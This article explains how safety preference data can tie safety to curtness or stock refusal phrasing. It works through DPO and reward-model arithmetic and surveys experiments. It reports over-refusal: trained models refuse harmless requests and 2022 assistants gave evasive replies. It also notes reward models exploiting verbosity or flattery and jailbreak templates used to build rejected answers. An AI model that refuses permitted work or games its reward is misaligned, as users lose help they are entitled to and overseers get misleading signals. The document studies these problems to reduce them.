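# Confounded preference pairs: how safety training data link safety with poor output, and how to build pairs that do not

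## What a confounded preference pair is

Developers of language and image models rely heavily on preference pairs to shape how a model behaves. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training on many pairs makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely. Developers use them to teach accuracy, tone and safety. Safety here means leaving out material that would help someone do harm. Pairs are confounded when the safer output in most of them also differs from the other in some further, regular way. It may be shorter, vaguer or, if it is a picture, less sharp. The labels then fit two explanations equally well, safety and the other difference, and a model can learn either or a mixture of both.

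### One prompt and three answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) discusses a prompt that asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. The wording doesn't show whether the person runs firework displays or wants to hurt someone. OpenAI's model o3 answered in full, with calculations and a list of components. When a prompt asked for the same information but sounded slightly more malicious, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained by a newer method, declined to give the numbers but named the fire-safety standards for professional displays, told the user which figures to request from the manufacturer, and offered to draft a checklist for vendors or a circuit template with the values left blank.

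The example now has three answers: one unsafe and detailed, one safe and curt, and one safe and detailed. We treat all three as replies to the original prompt and assume an editor has trimmed the two detailed ones to the same length.

When the refusal is paired with the unsafe answer, a labeller who cares only about safety would mark the refusal as chosen. So would a labeller who just likes short answers, apologies, or answers without tables. If the safe, detailed answer replaces the refusal, the labeller who likes short answers has no reason to prefer either answer, so brevity cannot explain why the safe answer consistently wins. Pairing the refusal with the safe, detailed answer is also informative, because both are safe.

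| Chosen | Rejected | Does a taste for safety explain the label? | Does a taste for brevity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, curt | Unsafe, detailed | Yes | Yes |
| Safe, detailed | Unsafe, detailed | Yes | No, the lengths are equal |
| Safe, detailed | Safe, curt | No, both are safe | No, it predicts the opposite |

### From labels to scores

A label records very little because the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labellers can therefore choose a refusal over dangerous instructions without judging it a good reply. Individual labels are also noisy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that their own researchers agreed with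 their paid labellers only about 63% of the time.

To turn labels into a training signal, developers often fit a reward model, which gives any output a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to labels. It sets the chance of preferring output A to output B equal to the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. For each pair, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen output's lead grows. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

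Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. An output scores highly if the model in training gives it a higher probability than a frozen reference copy does. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

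−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output given the prompt, π_ref is the reference copy's probability, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

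Both losses depend only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of features. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences within each pair.

If a model scores answers with weight a on safety and weight b on brevity, and the refusal exceeds the unsafe answer by one unit on each, the score difference is a + b. Weights of 2 and 0 produce the same loss as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, so no number of such pairs will favour a model that scores safety over one that scores brevity. The two detailed answers differ by one unit of safety and none of brevity, so their score difference is a, and the chosen answer scores higher only if a is positive. A large network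 doesn't have two separate weights like these, but the ambiguity is in the data, so training a larger network on the same pairs doesn't remove it.

### If only safety changed

Brevity in this example is a nuisance feature, meaning that it differs within pairs but the developers do not intend to reward or punish it. Many papers call this a "spurious feature." Preference pairs are confounded when a nuisance feature varies together with the intended attribute, so the labels could reflect either one. The problem becomes clear when we ask what the label would be if only safety changed.

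*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) frames this question in terms of causal inference. Each labeller would give some label to any possible pair of answers, but the dataset records labels only for the pairs that the labeller saw. If nobody saw a pair that differed only in safety, the data contain no direct answer, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the ideal remedy as a version of the same answer with one attribute changed and every outside influence on the text held constant. Nobody can produce exactly that for text, so the method uses a language model to write approximations. Even in the ideal version, changing one attribute can change others that depend on it. Length can be such a mediator, because removing harmful instructions can also shorten the answer.

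Whether a feature counts as a nuisance is partly a decision about what the dataset should teach. Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious when, by design, it should not influence the deployed model. They assume that preferences stay the same when only spurious features change, but add that such features may well sway annotators in practice. Length is hard to classify this way because people do care how long an answer is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best level of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. Brevity is a nuisance when the aim is to teach safety, but another dataset could be designed specifically to teach it.

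Statistics textbooks use "confounding" more narrowly, for a third variable that causes both the treatment and the outcome. In preference data, the treatment is the prompt with its two answers, and the outcome is the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that confounding in this strict sense concerns who scores the texts, not what they contain. Their example is a group of medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2026), Le, Nguyen and colleagues find the same structure in Anthropic's public dataset. Workers in its helpfulness mode wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness, while workers in its harmlessness mode wrote provocations and judged harm. The mode therefore shaped both the prompts and the labels, and the researchers correct for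 it by averaging over the two modes during training.

That correction would not fix the fireworks refusal, because the safe answer would still be the curt one within the harmlessness mode. "Confounded pairs" is the looser term and needs no third variable, only a nuisance feature that the labels cannot separate from safety. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this "limited latent positivity" rather than confounding, meaning that some combinations of features are rare or missing. Statisticians call it a lack of overlap.

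To measure how much confounding lowers accuracy, they also built training sets from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, and varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled every pair with one fixed formula that used both features, then tested the reward models on pairs where the correlation was reversed. Models trained without the correlation picked the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models trained with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the damage. Because both features counted toward the labels, the models' error was to weigh them wrongly, not to rely on something irrelevant. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the setting is plausible.

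### Where the link comes from

Part of the link can be in place before anyone applies a label, because safe and unsafe outputs often come from different procedures. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a recent pipeline. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes chosen answers from much the same process that produced the model's earlier training examples. The rejected answers come from jailbreak templates, which are prompt wrappers that coax a model past its safety training, or from direct prompting followed by a classifier that picks out the harmful results. Whatever else tends to distinguish jailbroken text from ordinary text may then distinguish rejected from chosen. The pipeline does contain a counterweight. For harmless prompts the rejected answers are over-refusals, meaning refusals of requests that deserved an answer, so refusing does not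 always win. (*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links over-refusal to training answers that open with a refusal sentence.)

NVIDIA's pipeline also generates candidates with five different models, then draws one chosen and one rejected answer at random, so the two can come from models with different habits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs built from two models each and found that a simple classifier could tell the models apart by style alone. In the pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, length alone gave DPO an easy shortcut. The study did not alter these features during training, so it does not show how much of the resulting poor performance they caused. In *More is Less* (2025), models trained on their own outputs resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on a mixture of their own and outside answers, even though the loss on the mixed pairs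 fell quickly. *More is Less* tentatively suggests that the mixed pairs offered an easy way to tell chosen from rejected answers, which would explain why the loss fell quickly with little gain in safety.

Annotators also introduce links between safety and poor output. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that when safety instructions are vague, annotators rely on their personal biases, and the resulting model can become overcautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured replies that gave users who mentioned self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Better instructions can fix such problems, but the data must then be relabelled. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting among the common biases in preference data and considers them easier to detect and reduce than,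 for example, a preference for flattery.

The remaining source of the link is a real tradeoff between safety and specificity. In the fireworks prompt, a display technician would want the currents and resistances, but those details also make the answer dangerous. Any safe reply has to leave them out, which makes it less specific. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where the danger of an answer rises directly with its level of detail. Relabelling or rewriting can't remove this part of the link, and a model trained on a dataset that left it out would learn something false.

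GPT-5's reply left out the numbers, while the refusal also left out the standards, the manufacturer's data and the offer of a checklist. Safety required leaving out only the numbers. The other omissions come from how somebody chose to make the answer safe, and a label that prefers the refusal to the unsafe answer rewards both kinds of omission together.

### Evasive assistants in 2022

In an early example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in April 2022 that many of their trained models had given the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They thought a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a harmful prompt, and such a reply is easier to learn than a good answer.

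The team's method of collecting data made the problem worse. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. After the first exchange, the data therefore contained almost no examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, like the safe, detailed answer in the fireworks example. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

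By December the company's explanation had shifted toward the annotators. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs, and that the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The two explanations are compatible, because annotators can't reward a good safe answer if they are never shown one. Both explanations come from the people who built the assistants, and neither paper isolates one cause by experiment.

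*Constitutional AI* aimed to train an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging, using harmlessness labels from an AI model instead of from people. For the human evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, the comparison in the bottom row of the table above. Anthropic kept that rule in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), where a model that had become less helpful also did worse on the harmlessness comparisons because workers marked it down for evasiveness. A harmlessness score from those tests therefore partly measures evasiveness.

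## How training turns a correlation into a learned trade-off

When preference labels are consistent with a preference for either safety or brevity, training still gives each a specific weight. These weights determine the rate at which the model trades safety for brevity. For simple models, the DPO loss determines that rate exactly.

### What each pair does to the weights

Take again the simplified case in which Moya and colleagues score answers by a weighted sum of features. For one pair, let Δ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let w be the weights that training has added to the reference model. The model then gives the chosen answer a probability P = σ(β w·Δ). One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the weights by

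learning rate × β × (1 − P) × Δ

The update applies to every feature that differs within the pair, in proportion to the size of the difference. The expression treats intended and nuisance features the same way. The factor 1 − P makes updates larger for wrongly ranked pairs.

At the start, the model is identical to its reference copy, so P is ½ for every pair and the average first step is proportional to the mean feature difference. If chosen answers are shorter on average, brevity gains weight immediately. As its weight grows, pairs in which the shorter answer won contribute less to the update, and pairs in which the longer answer won contribute more. The weight stops rising when these contributions balance, and it can fall if another feature explains the same labels better. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues from the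 same gradient, for recommender systems, that the weight on a spurious feature keeps increasing during training, but the increase need not last long because of this balancing.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models. Moya and colleagues point out that setting β to 1 and the reference weights to zero turns the DPO loss into the ordinary reward-model loss. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes how, in practice, reward models reach high scores by relying on verbosity, an agreeable tone or flattery.

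### A worked example

Suppose the chosen answer is always the safer one and is also shorter in 80% of pairs. The model misidentifies the safer answer in 15% of pairs, regardless of which answer is shorter. The safety difference is +1 if the model identifies the chosen answer as safer and −1 if it identifies the rejected answer as safer. The brevity difference is +1 if the chosen answer is shorter and −1 if it is longer. Let β = 1. The table shows 100 such pairs and the values of P at the solution derived below.

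| Chosen answer, as the model sees it | Pairs per 100 | P at the solution | Remaining pull: pairs × (1 − P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks safer, shorter | 68 | 0.958 | 2.87 |
| Looks safer, longer | 17 | 0.586 | 7.03 |
| Looks less safe, shorter | 12 | 0.414 | 7.03 |
| Looks less safe, longer | 3 | 0.042 | 2.87 |

An answer that looks safer and is shorter than the other is preferred in 68 pairs and rejected in 3 (the bottom row). The training loss is lowest when the model's odds match these counts, so the safety and brevity weights must add up to ln(68/3) = 3.12. An answer that looks safer but is longer is preferred in 17 pairs and rejected in 12, so the safety weight minus the brevity weight must be ln(17/12) = 0.35. Solving the two equations gives a safety weight of 1.73 and a brevity weight of 1.39.

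These weights equal the log-odds of each feature taken alone, ln(0.85/0.15) and ln(0.80/0.20), because the model's detection errors don't depend on length. If we score length instead of brevity, its weight is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. The last column of the table confirms the solution, because the pulls on both weights cancel. Pairs that look safer raise the safety weight with a total pull of 9.90, and pairs that look less safe lower it by the same amount.

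For two equally safe answers the safety term drops out, and the model prefers the shorter with probability σ(1.39) = 0.80. The labeller in this example never cared about length. The 80% was a fact about how safe answers happened to look, and training has converted it into a preference of the same strength. (No training pair contained two equally safe answers, so this preference is an extrapolation.)

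Being shorter offsets about 80% (1.39/1.73) of a full safety difference. If scores scale in proportion to the safety difference, an answer that is half a unit safer but longer would lose to the shorter, less safe one with probability 0.63.

On these pairs, a model that used only safety would reach an average loss of 0.42, and adding the brevity weight lowers it to 0.32. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the general point that DPO can reduce its loss through any spurious feature that predicts the winner. But ranking accuracy is 85% with or without the brevity weight, because the larger safety weight decides the order of every pair. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the model had learned anything about length.

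Length decides every ranking once brevity predicts the preferred answer better than the safety difference the model detects. If the model detected that difference in only 75% of pairs, the safety weight would be ln 3 = 1.10, below brevity's 1.39. Accuracy would then be 80% on pairs like the training data, but 20% on a set where the safer answer was longer in 80% of pairs.

### The two channels in the formula

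Moya and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, derive a formula for the nuisance weight that covers many features at once. They replace the logistic curve with a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, which is accurate while score differences stay small, and then find the weights at which the average update is zero. With one intended feature, safety, and one nuisance feature, the formula needs five averages over the training pairs:

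- m_S and m_N are the mean safety and nuisance differences, chosen minus rejected.
- V_S and V_N are the means of the squared differences.
- K is the mean of the safety difference times the nuisance difference.

Write R = V_S − K²/V_N for the variation in safety that remains after removing what the nuisance feature predicts. The nuisance weight is then

w_N = (2/β) × (1/V_N) × [ (1 + K²/(V_N R)) × m_N − (K/R) × m_S ]

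The factor 2/β is larger when β is small, because a small β lets training move further from the reference model and learn larger weights. Dividing by V_N adjusts for the scale of the nuisance feature. Inside the brackets, the term with m_N is what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. It is nonzero whenever chosen answers have more or less of the nuisance feature on average than rejected ones, and its multiplier grows as safety and the nuisance feature become harder to tell apart. The term with m_S is correlation leakage, which passes part of the safety signal to the nuisance feature because the two are correlated.

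The leakage term usually reduces the nuisance weight, although its name suggests an increase. When safer answers tend to be shorter, K and m_S are both positive, and the term is subtracted because safety already accounts for some of the brevity of chosen answers. In the worked example, mean bias contributes 1.46 and leakage subtracts 0.71, leaving 0.74. K is 0.42 there, even though the detection errors are unrelated to length, because K is a raw average of products. Two features that both favour the chosen answer therefore give a positive K without being correlated in the usual sense.

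Leakage alone can give length a nonzero weight, even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. Suppose the mean length difference is zero and the chosen answer is shorter in exactly half of the pairs, but the model judges safety correctly 95% of the time when the chosen answer is shorter and only 75% of the time when it is longer. The exact logistic solution then gives brevity a weight of −0.69. The model has learned to favour longer answers to compensate for its lower accuracy in recognising when they are safe.

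In the main example, the straight-line approximation gets the direction right but underestimates the size, giving 1.09 for safety and 0.74 for brevity against exact values of 1.73 and 1.39. Moya and colleagues put the error in σ below 0.02 for score differences up to 1, but the differences here reach 3.12. For larger differences, they rescale the formula by the average steepness of the logistic curve. That worked in their simulations, but here it gives values that are too high, such as about 1.9 for brevity.

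### When the correlation should teach nothing

Moya and colleagues state in their main theorem that the nuisance weight is "generically" nonzero if either the mean nuisance difference or K is nonzero. The exception is when the two bracketed terms cancel exactly. They treat this case as negligible because the values of the averages that produce it have measure zero among all possible values.

Bradley–Terry labels produce that exception. Suppose labellers judge only safety and prefer the safer answer with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model's input includes the same safety difference they use. A model with the labellers' safety weight and no length weight then assigns every pair its true probability, which minimises the average logistic loss. Unless length and safety are perfectly correlated, no other weights produce those probabilities, so the optimum gives length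 zero weight however strong the correlation is.

The cancellation is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

w_N = (2/β) × (V_S m_N − K m_S) / (V_S V_N − K²)

The weight is zero when m_N = (K/V_S) × m_S, that is, when chosen answers are shorter by exactly as much as their extra safety predicts. Bradley–Terry labels with safety weight w* satisfy this condition when score differences are small, because they make m_S equal to (β/2) V_S w* and m_N equal to (β/2) K w*. The labelling rule therefore ties the means to the second moments.

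A small change to the worked example shows the difference. The model now detects safety perfectly, but the labellers mistakenly choose the less safe answer in 15% of pairs. The safer answer is still the shorter one in 80% of pairs.

| | Model misjudges safety in 15% of pairs | Labellers choose the less safe answer in 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen looks safer, shorter | 68 | 68 |
| Chosen looks safer, longer | 17 | 17 |
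| Chosen looks less safe, shorter | 12 | 3 |
| Chosen looks less safe, longer | 3 | 12 |
| Mean-bias term | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Leakage term | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Brevity weight, formula | 0.74 | 0 |
| Brevity weight, exact | 1.39 | 0 |

Only two rows of counts have changed places. If the model is at fault, the winner in the 15 pairs where the answer that looks safer loses is actually the safer one and usually short, so favouring shorter answers helps correct the model's mistakes. If the labellers are at fault, the winner in those pairs really is less safe and usually long. An answer that looks safer then wins by 68 to 12 when it is shorter and by 17 to 3 when it is longer. These odds are the same, so length adds no information. Yet 71% of the chosen answers are shorter, which a developer who only counted lengths would take as a warning.

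The theorem holds for averages that can take any values, but it doesn't show that DPO must learn a nuisance feature from labels that follow a Bradley–Terry model based only on safety. Moya and colleagues assume that the true nuisance weight is zero, and they say their theory does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

Their linear simulations generate data in three ways, only one of which tests the disputed case. In one, they draw feature differences with a nonzero mean and use no labeller, and the nuisance weight approaches the formula's value. In another, the simulated labeller rewards the nuisance features directly, so a nonzero weight is correct.

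In the relevant simulation, the labeller uses only the causal features, which determine which answer is better, but the nuisance features correlate with them. The nuisance weight overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted down, but was still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation, but the weight would follow a similar path if it were slowly returning to an optimum of zero.

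### What brings the weight back

Imperfect detection, as in the worked example, may be the most common way that real preference data depart from the ideal case. A model often has only a rough internal measure of whether an answer would help someone do harm, but it can easily measure length exactly. The less accurate its measure of safety, the more a correlated nuisance feature helps it predict which answer was preferred.

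Labels that are almost never wrong have a similar effect, even with perfect detection. If the safer answer always wins and is shorter in 80% of pairs, training can keep lowering the loss by raising the safety weight without limit. Meanwhile, the brevity weight settles at ½ ln(80/20) = 0.69. Brevity therefore matters less and less relative to safety, but between two equally safe answers the model still prefers the shorter with probability ⅔. Automatic labelling by a classifier or a fixed rule can come close to this case.

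Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, also assume that labels never favour the worse answer. They assume unlimited data and no perfect correlation between nuisance and causal features, and conclude that the trained model still gives spurious features some weight, as in the example above. But their proof also assumes that weights change little during training. Labels that are never wrong keep pushing the weights up, so the proof describes the early stages of training better than the end.

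Overlap also matters. In one of Moya and colleagues' reward-model simulations, a causal feature and the nuisance feature always changed together. As with the fireworks refusal, the data determined only the sum of the two weights, so adding more comparisons did not remove the nuisance weight. When there is some overlap but not much, the optimal nuisance weight may still be zero, but training takes far longer to reach it. Early in training, with both features on the same scale and a correlation of 0.6, separating the two features is four times slower than learning their combined weight. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 200 times slower.

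Stopping early therefore leaves some nuisance weight behind. In the example with labeller mistakes, the first update gives brevity 60% as much weight as safety (0.42 against 0.70), and later updates have to remove it. Limiting the size of the weights has a similar effect. If the combined length of the weight vector in that example can't exceed 1, the best permitted weights are about 0.97 for safety and 0.26 for brevity, because spreading weight over correlated features lets a short vector fit the labels better. Developers usually keep a model close to its reference copy and train it briefly, so the model may have nuisance weights that the mathematical optimum would not contain.

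The remaining departure is that labellers may simply like the nuisance feature, in which case the model has learned their taste correctly.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A nuisance weight does no harm while the correlation that produced it holds. Moya and colleagues split a deployed model's shortfall into two parts. Estimation error is the gap between a model trained on n pairs and one trained on unlimited pairs of the same kind, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Shift error is the gap between that unlimited-data model and the best model for the conditions of use. They call shift error irreducible because it doesn't depend on n.

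If the safety differences stay the same on average, the model's objective (its average log-likelihood, which training maximises) changes at deployment by approximately

(β/2) × w_N × (mean nuisance difference in use − mean nuisance difference in training)

A correlation in the training data causes harm only if the model gives the correlated feature a nonzero weight and the correlation changes in the wrong direction after training. In one of Moya and colleagues' examples, a model learned from safe answers full of hedges. If safe answers contain no more hedges than unsafe ones once the model is in use, it underrates direct safe answers. If unsafe answers contain more hedges, it can rate them as safe.

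In the worked example, the model with a brevity weight has a loss of 0.32 while the correlation holds, 0.55 when length is unrelated to safety, and 0.78 when the correlation is reversed. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. A model that used only safety would have a loss of 0.42 in all three cases, so the brevity weight lowers the loss slightly in training but raises it by more in the other two cases. Ranking accuracy is 85% throughout because safety still decides the order, but a developer who used the scores as a reward for further training would pass on the error in their size.

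The error is "irreducible" only in the sense that adding more pairs of the same kind does not remove it. Matched pairs and tied pairs can help because they break the correlation, which changes the optimum. If the optimum already gives the nuisance feature no weight, a change in that feature alone adds no shift error, and more data solve the problem.

To test the effect of dataset size in a nonlinear model, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 synthetic pairs, then tested it on pairs in which the nuisance features' correlation with the preferred response was reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25% across the whole range. Random guessing would score 50%, so the network was following the nuisance features in most pairs. Moya and colleagues conclude in their lay summary that more training data do not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision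 changes.

Every answer had a hidden quality, and the simulated labeller compared answers on that quality. The network received a fixed random mixture of ten causal features, each with as much noise as signal, ten correlated nuisance features, and one shortcut that tracked quality at six times the strength with very little noise. Before mixing, the shortcut measured quality more than ten times as precisely as the average of the causal features. This is an extreme form of imperfect detection, so the flat line is what the theory predicts. It shows that 64 times more data cannot remove a shortcut that measures quality better than the intended signal does. Shortcuts in safety data may be weaker, and the 25% figure does not measure how weak they are.

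A companion experiment used linear models with five causal and five nuisance features and up to 50,000 pairs. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on pairs like the training data but levelled off just below 50% on pairs with the nuisance features reversed. The simulated labels depended only on the causal features, so by the argument above the models need not have put any weight on the nuisance features. But the team capped the size of the weights, which can spread weight onto correlated features, and did not report a run without the cap.

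### Results from language models

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, with DPO on 5,000 invented comparisons between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, and the preferred hotel was always the better one. Irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and staff numbers had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. The trained model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the team removed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it.

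These data had little overlap and no wrong labels, two of the conditions that bring back nuisance weight. Even so, the language model stayed above chance under reversal, unlike the small network, so it had learned a good deal about what makes a hotel better. This experiment did not vary the number of ordinary pairs, so the evidence that more data do not help comes from the smaller models.

With less artificial text, it is harder to identify which feature the model has learned. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared pairs written by two models with pairs from a varied pool, keeping the prompts and the quality gap the same. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the model being trained scores in the right order, differed by about 27% between the two settings. Because the quality gap, the intended difference, was the same in both, the study concludes that the model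 was picking up habits of the two writers.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, which Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers and uses no rejected ones. KTO uses unpaired answers, each marked as good or bad.

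The researchers built synthetic tasks in mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions from documents, and set the spurious correlation in the training data at 10% or 90%. They used two kinds of flaw: "feature ambiguity", where more than one feature fits the training examples, and "distributional narrowness", where the examples cover too small a range of cases.

Models often did worse at 90% than at 10%, but not always. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex, long-context tasks. No method was consistently the most robust, so replacing DPO with another loss is not a general solution. The cases without a decline are compatible with the theory, since a shortcut adds little when a model already detects the intended feature well. Shuieh and colleagues did not measure how well their models detected the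 intended features, so this explanation is untested.

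## What refusal data teach a model

A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a safe reply to a harmful request. It also opens with a stock phrase, contains almost no information, and usually follows a prompt with alarming words. When these features nearly always occur together, a model cannot learn from the data which of them matters. Models trained on such data tend to refuse some harmless requests too, especially ones that resemble harmful requests on the surface, a problem called over-refusal. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal*, a Llama model trained on ordinary refusals declined to explain both how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon.

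Refusals usually begin with one of a few stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

Alarming words have a less direct effect. Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, so a word in the prompt cannot by itself raise one answer's score above the other's, but the combination of that word with a refusal can. If "kill" appears in many prompts where the chosen answer is a refusal, and in few where the chosen answer is helpful, a model can learn to score refusals higher whenever the prompt contains "kill." Harmless prompts that contain the word and have a helpful chosen answer counteract this, so the number of them in a dataset matters.

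### Taking out the refusal sentence

*Refuse without Refusal* tested the stock refusal sentence by varying it while keeping the requests and explanations fixed. The researchers took 256 answers to harmful requests from a public safety dataset and rewrote each as one refusal sentence followed by an explanation. They made other versions by deleting, moving or replacing the refusal sentence. They then mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instruction examples and trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction or safety tuning, on the mixtures.

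The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each version. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so high numbers are good. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so low numbers are good.

| Training answers to harmful requests | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
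| Refusal sentence only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Explanation only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Explanation only, in generic terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Explanation only, naming the request | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

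Deleting the refusal sentence raised XSTest compliance from 0.39 to 0.71. Explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, raised it to 0.80. Deletion raised XSTest compliance in all four models, by 0.24 to 0.32.

Compliance with harmful requests rose a little. The largest rise was Mistral's on MaliciousInstruct, from 0 with the refusal sentence to 0.06 without it and 0.08 with request-specific explanations. The automatic judge may account for much of this rise, because GPT-5.1 rated the same Mistral conditions at 0, 0 and 0.01. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, Llama gave harmful answers about as often without the refusal sentence (0.20) as with it (0.21). It gave them more often when trained on the refusal sentence alone (0.25), so the explanation seems to provide much of the protection.

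Length does not explain the result. The explanations averaged 361 characters and the bare refusals 89, so the researchers also trained the four models on only the first sentence of each explanation, which averaged 98 characters. All four still answered far more harmless prompts than they did after training on bare refusals.

The most surprising row is "Thank you for asking!", a phrase that has nothing to do with refusing yet brought back most of the over-refusal. This is probably because it opened every answer to a harmful request, so it marked those answers as reliably as an apology would. Once the model has learned to open that way for prompts that look dangerous, it goes on to lecture. Varying the wording of the refusal recovered about half of the loss on XSTest, which also suggests that consistent wording matters alongside meaning.

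To test whether a model learns to associate a refusal sentence with particular words, the researchers put the sentence only in the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained one chosen keyword. They tried 50 harmless prompts for each of five keywords. With "shoot" as the keyword, compliance on harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while the four models trained with other keywords stayed at 0.88 or above. The result for "money" is weaker because compliance fell from 0.60 to 0.36 but also fell to 0.42 in every model trained with a different keyword. The effects specific to a keyword are between about three and eight prompts out of 50, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

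In another test, the researchers blanked out one prompt token at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response changed. They inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. After training on explanations alone, the influential words were relevant to the prompt's meaning in 78 of them. After training with the refusal sentence, they were relevant in 7, merely risky-sounding in 48 and meaningless in 24.

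The ordering held in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples. It also held when the researchers left the base models untrained and put two safety examples in the prompt.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected answers. Preference pairs that always choose a refusal over a harmful answer also consistently favor the stock phrase, so they could plausibly have a similar effect. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, though, preference data can also mark an over-refusal as the rejected answer, as NVIDIA's pipeline does. Nobody has yet repeated the refusal-sentence experiment with DPO or a reward model.

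### Harmless words that become triggers

Refusal data also contain a great deal of harmless language. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also pairs the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" with a refusal. The paper calls such phrases refusal triggers, which it defines as the cues that remain in a harmful training prompt after the signs of harmful intent are removed.

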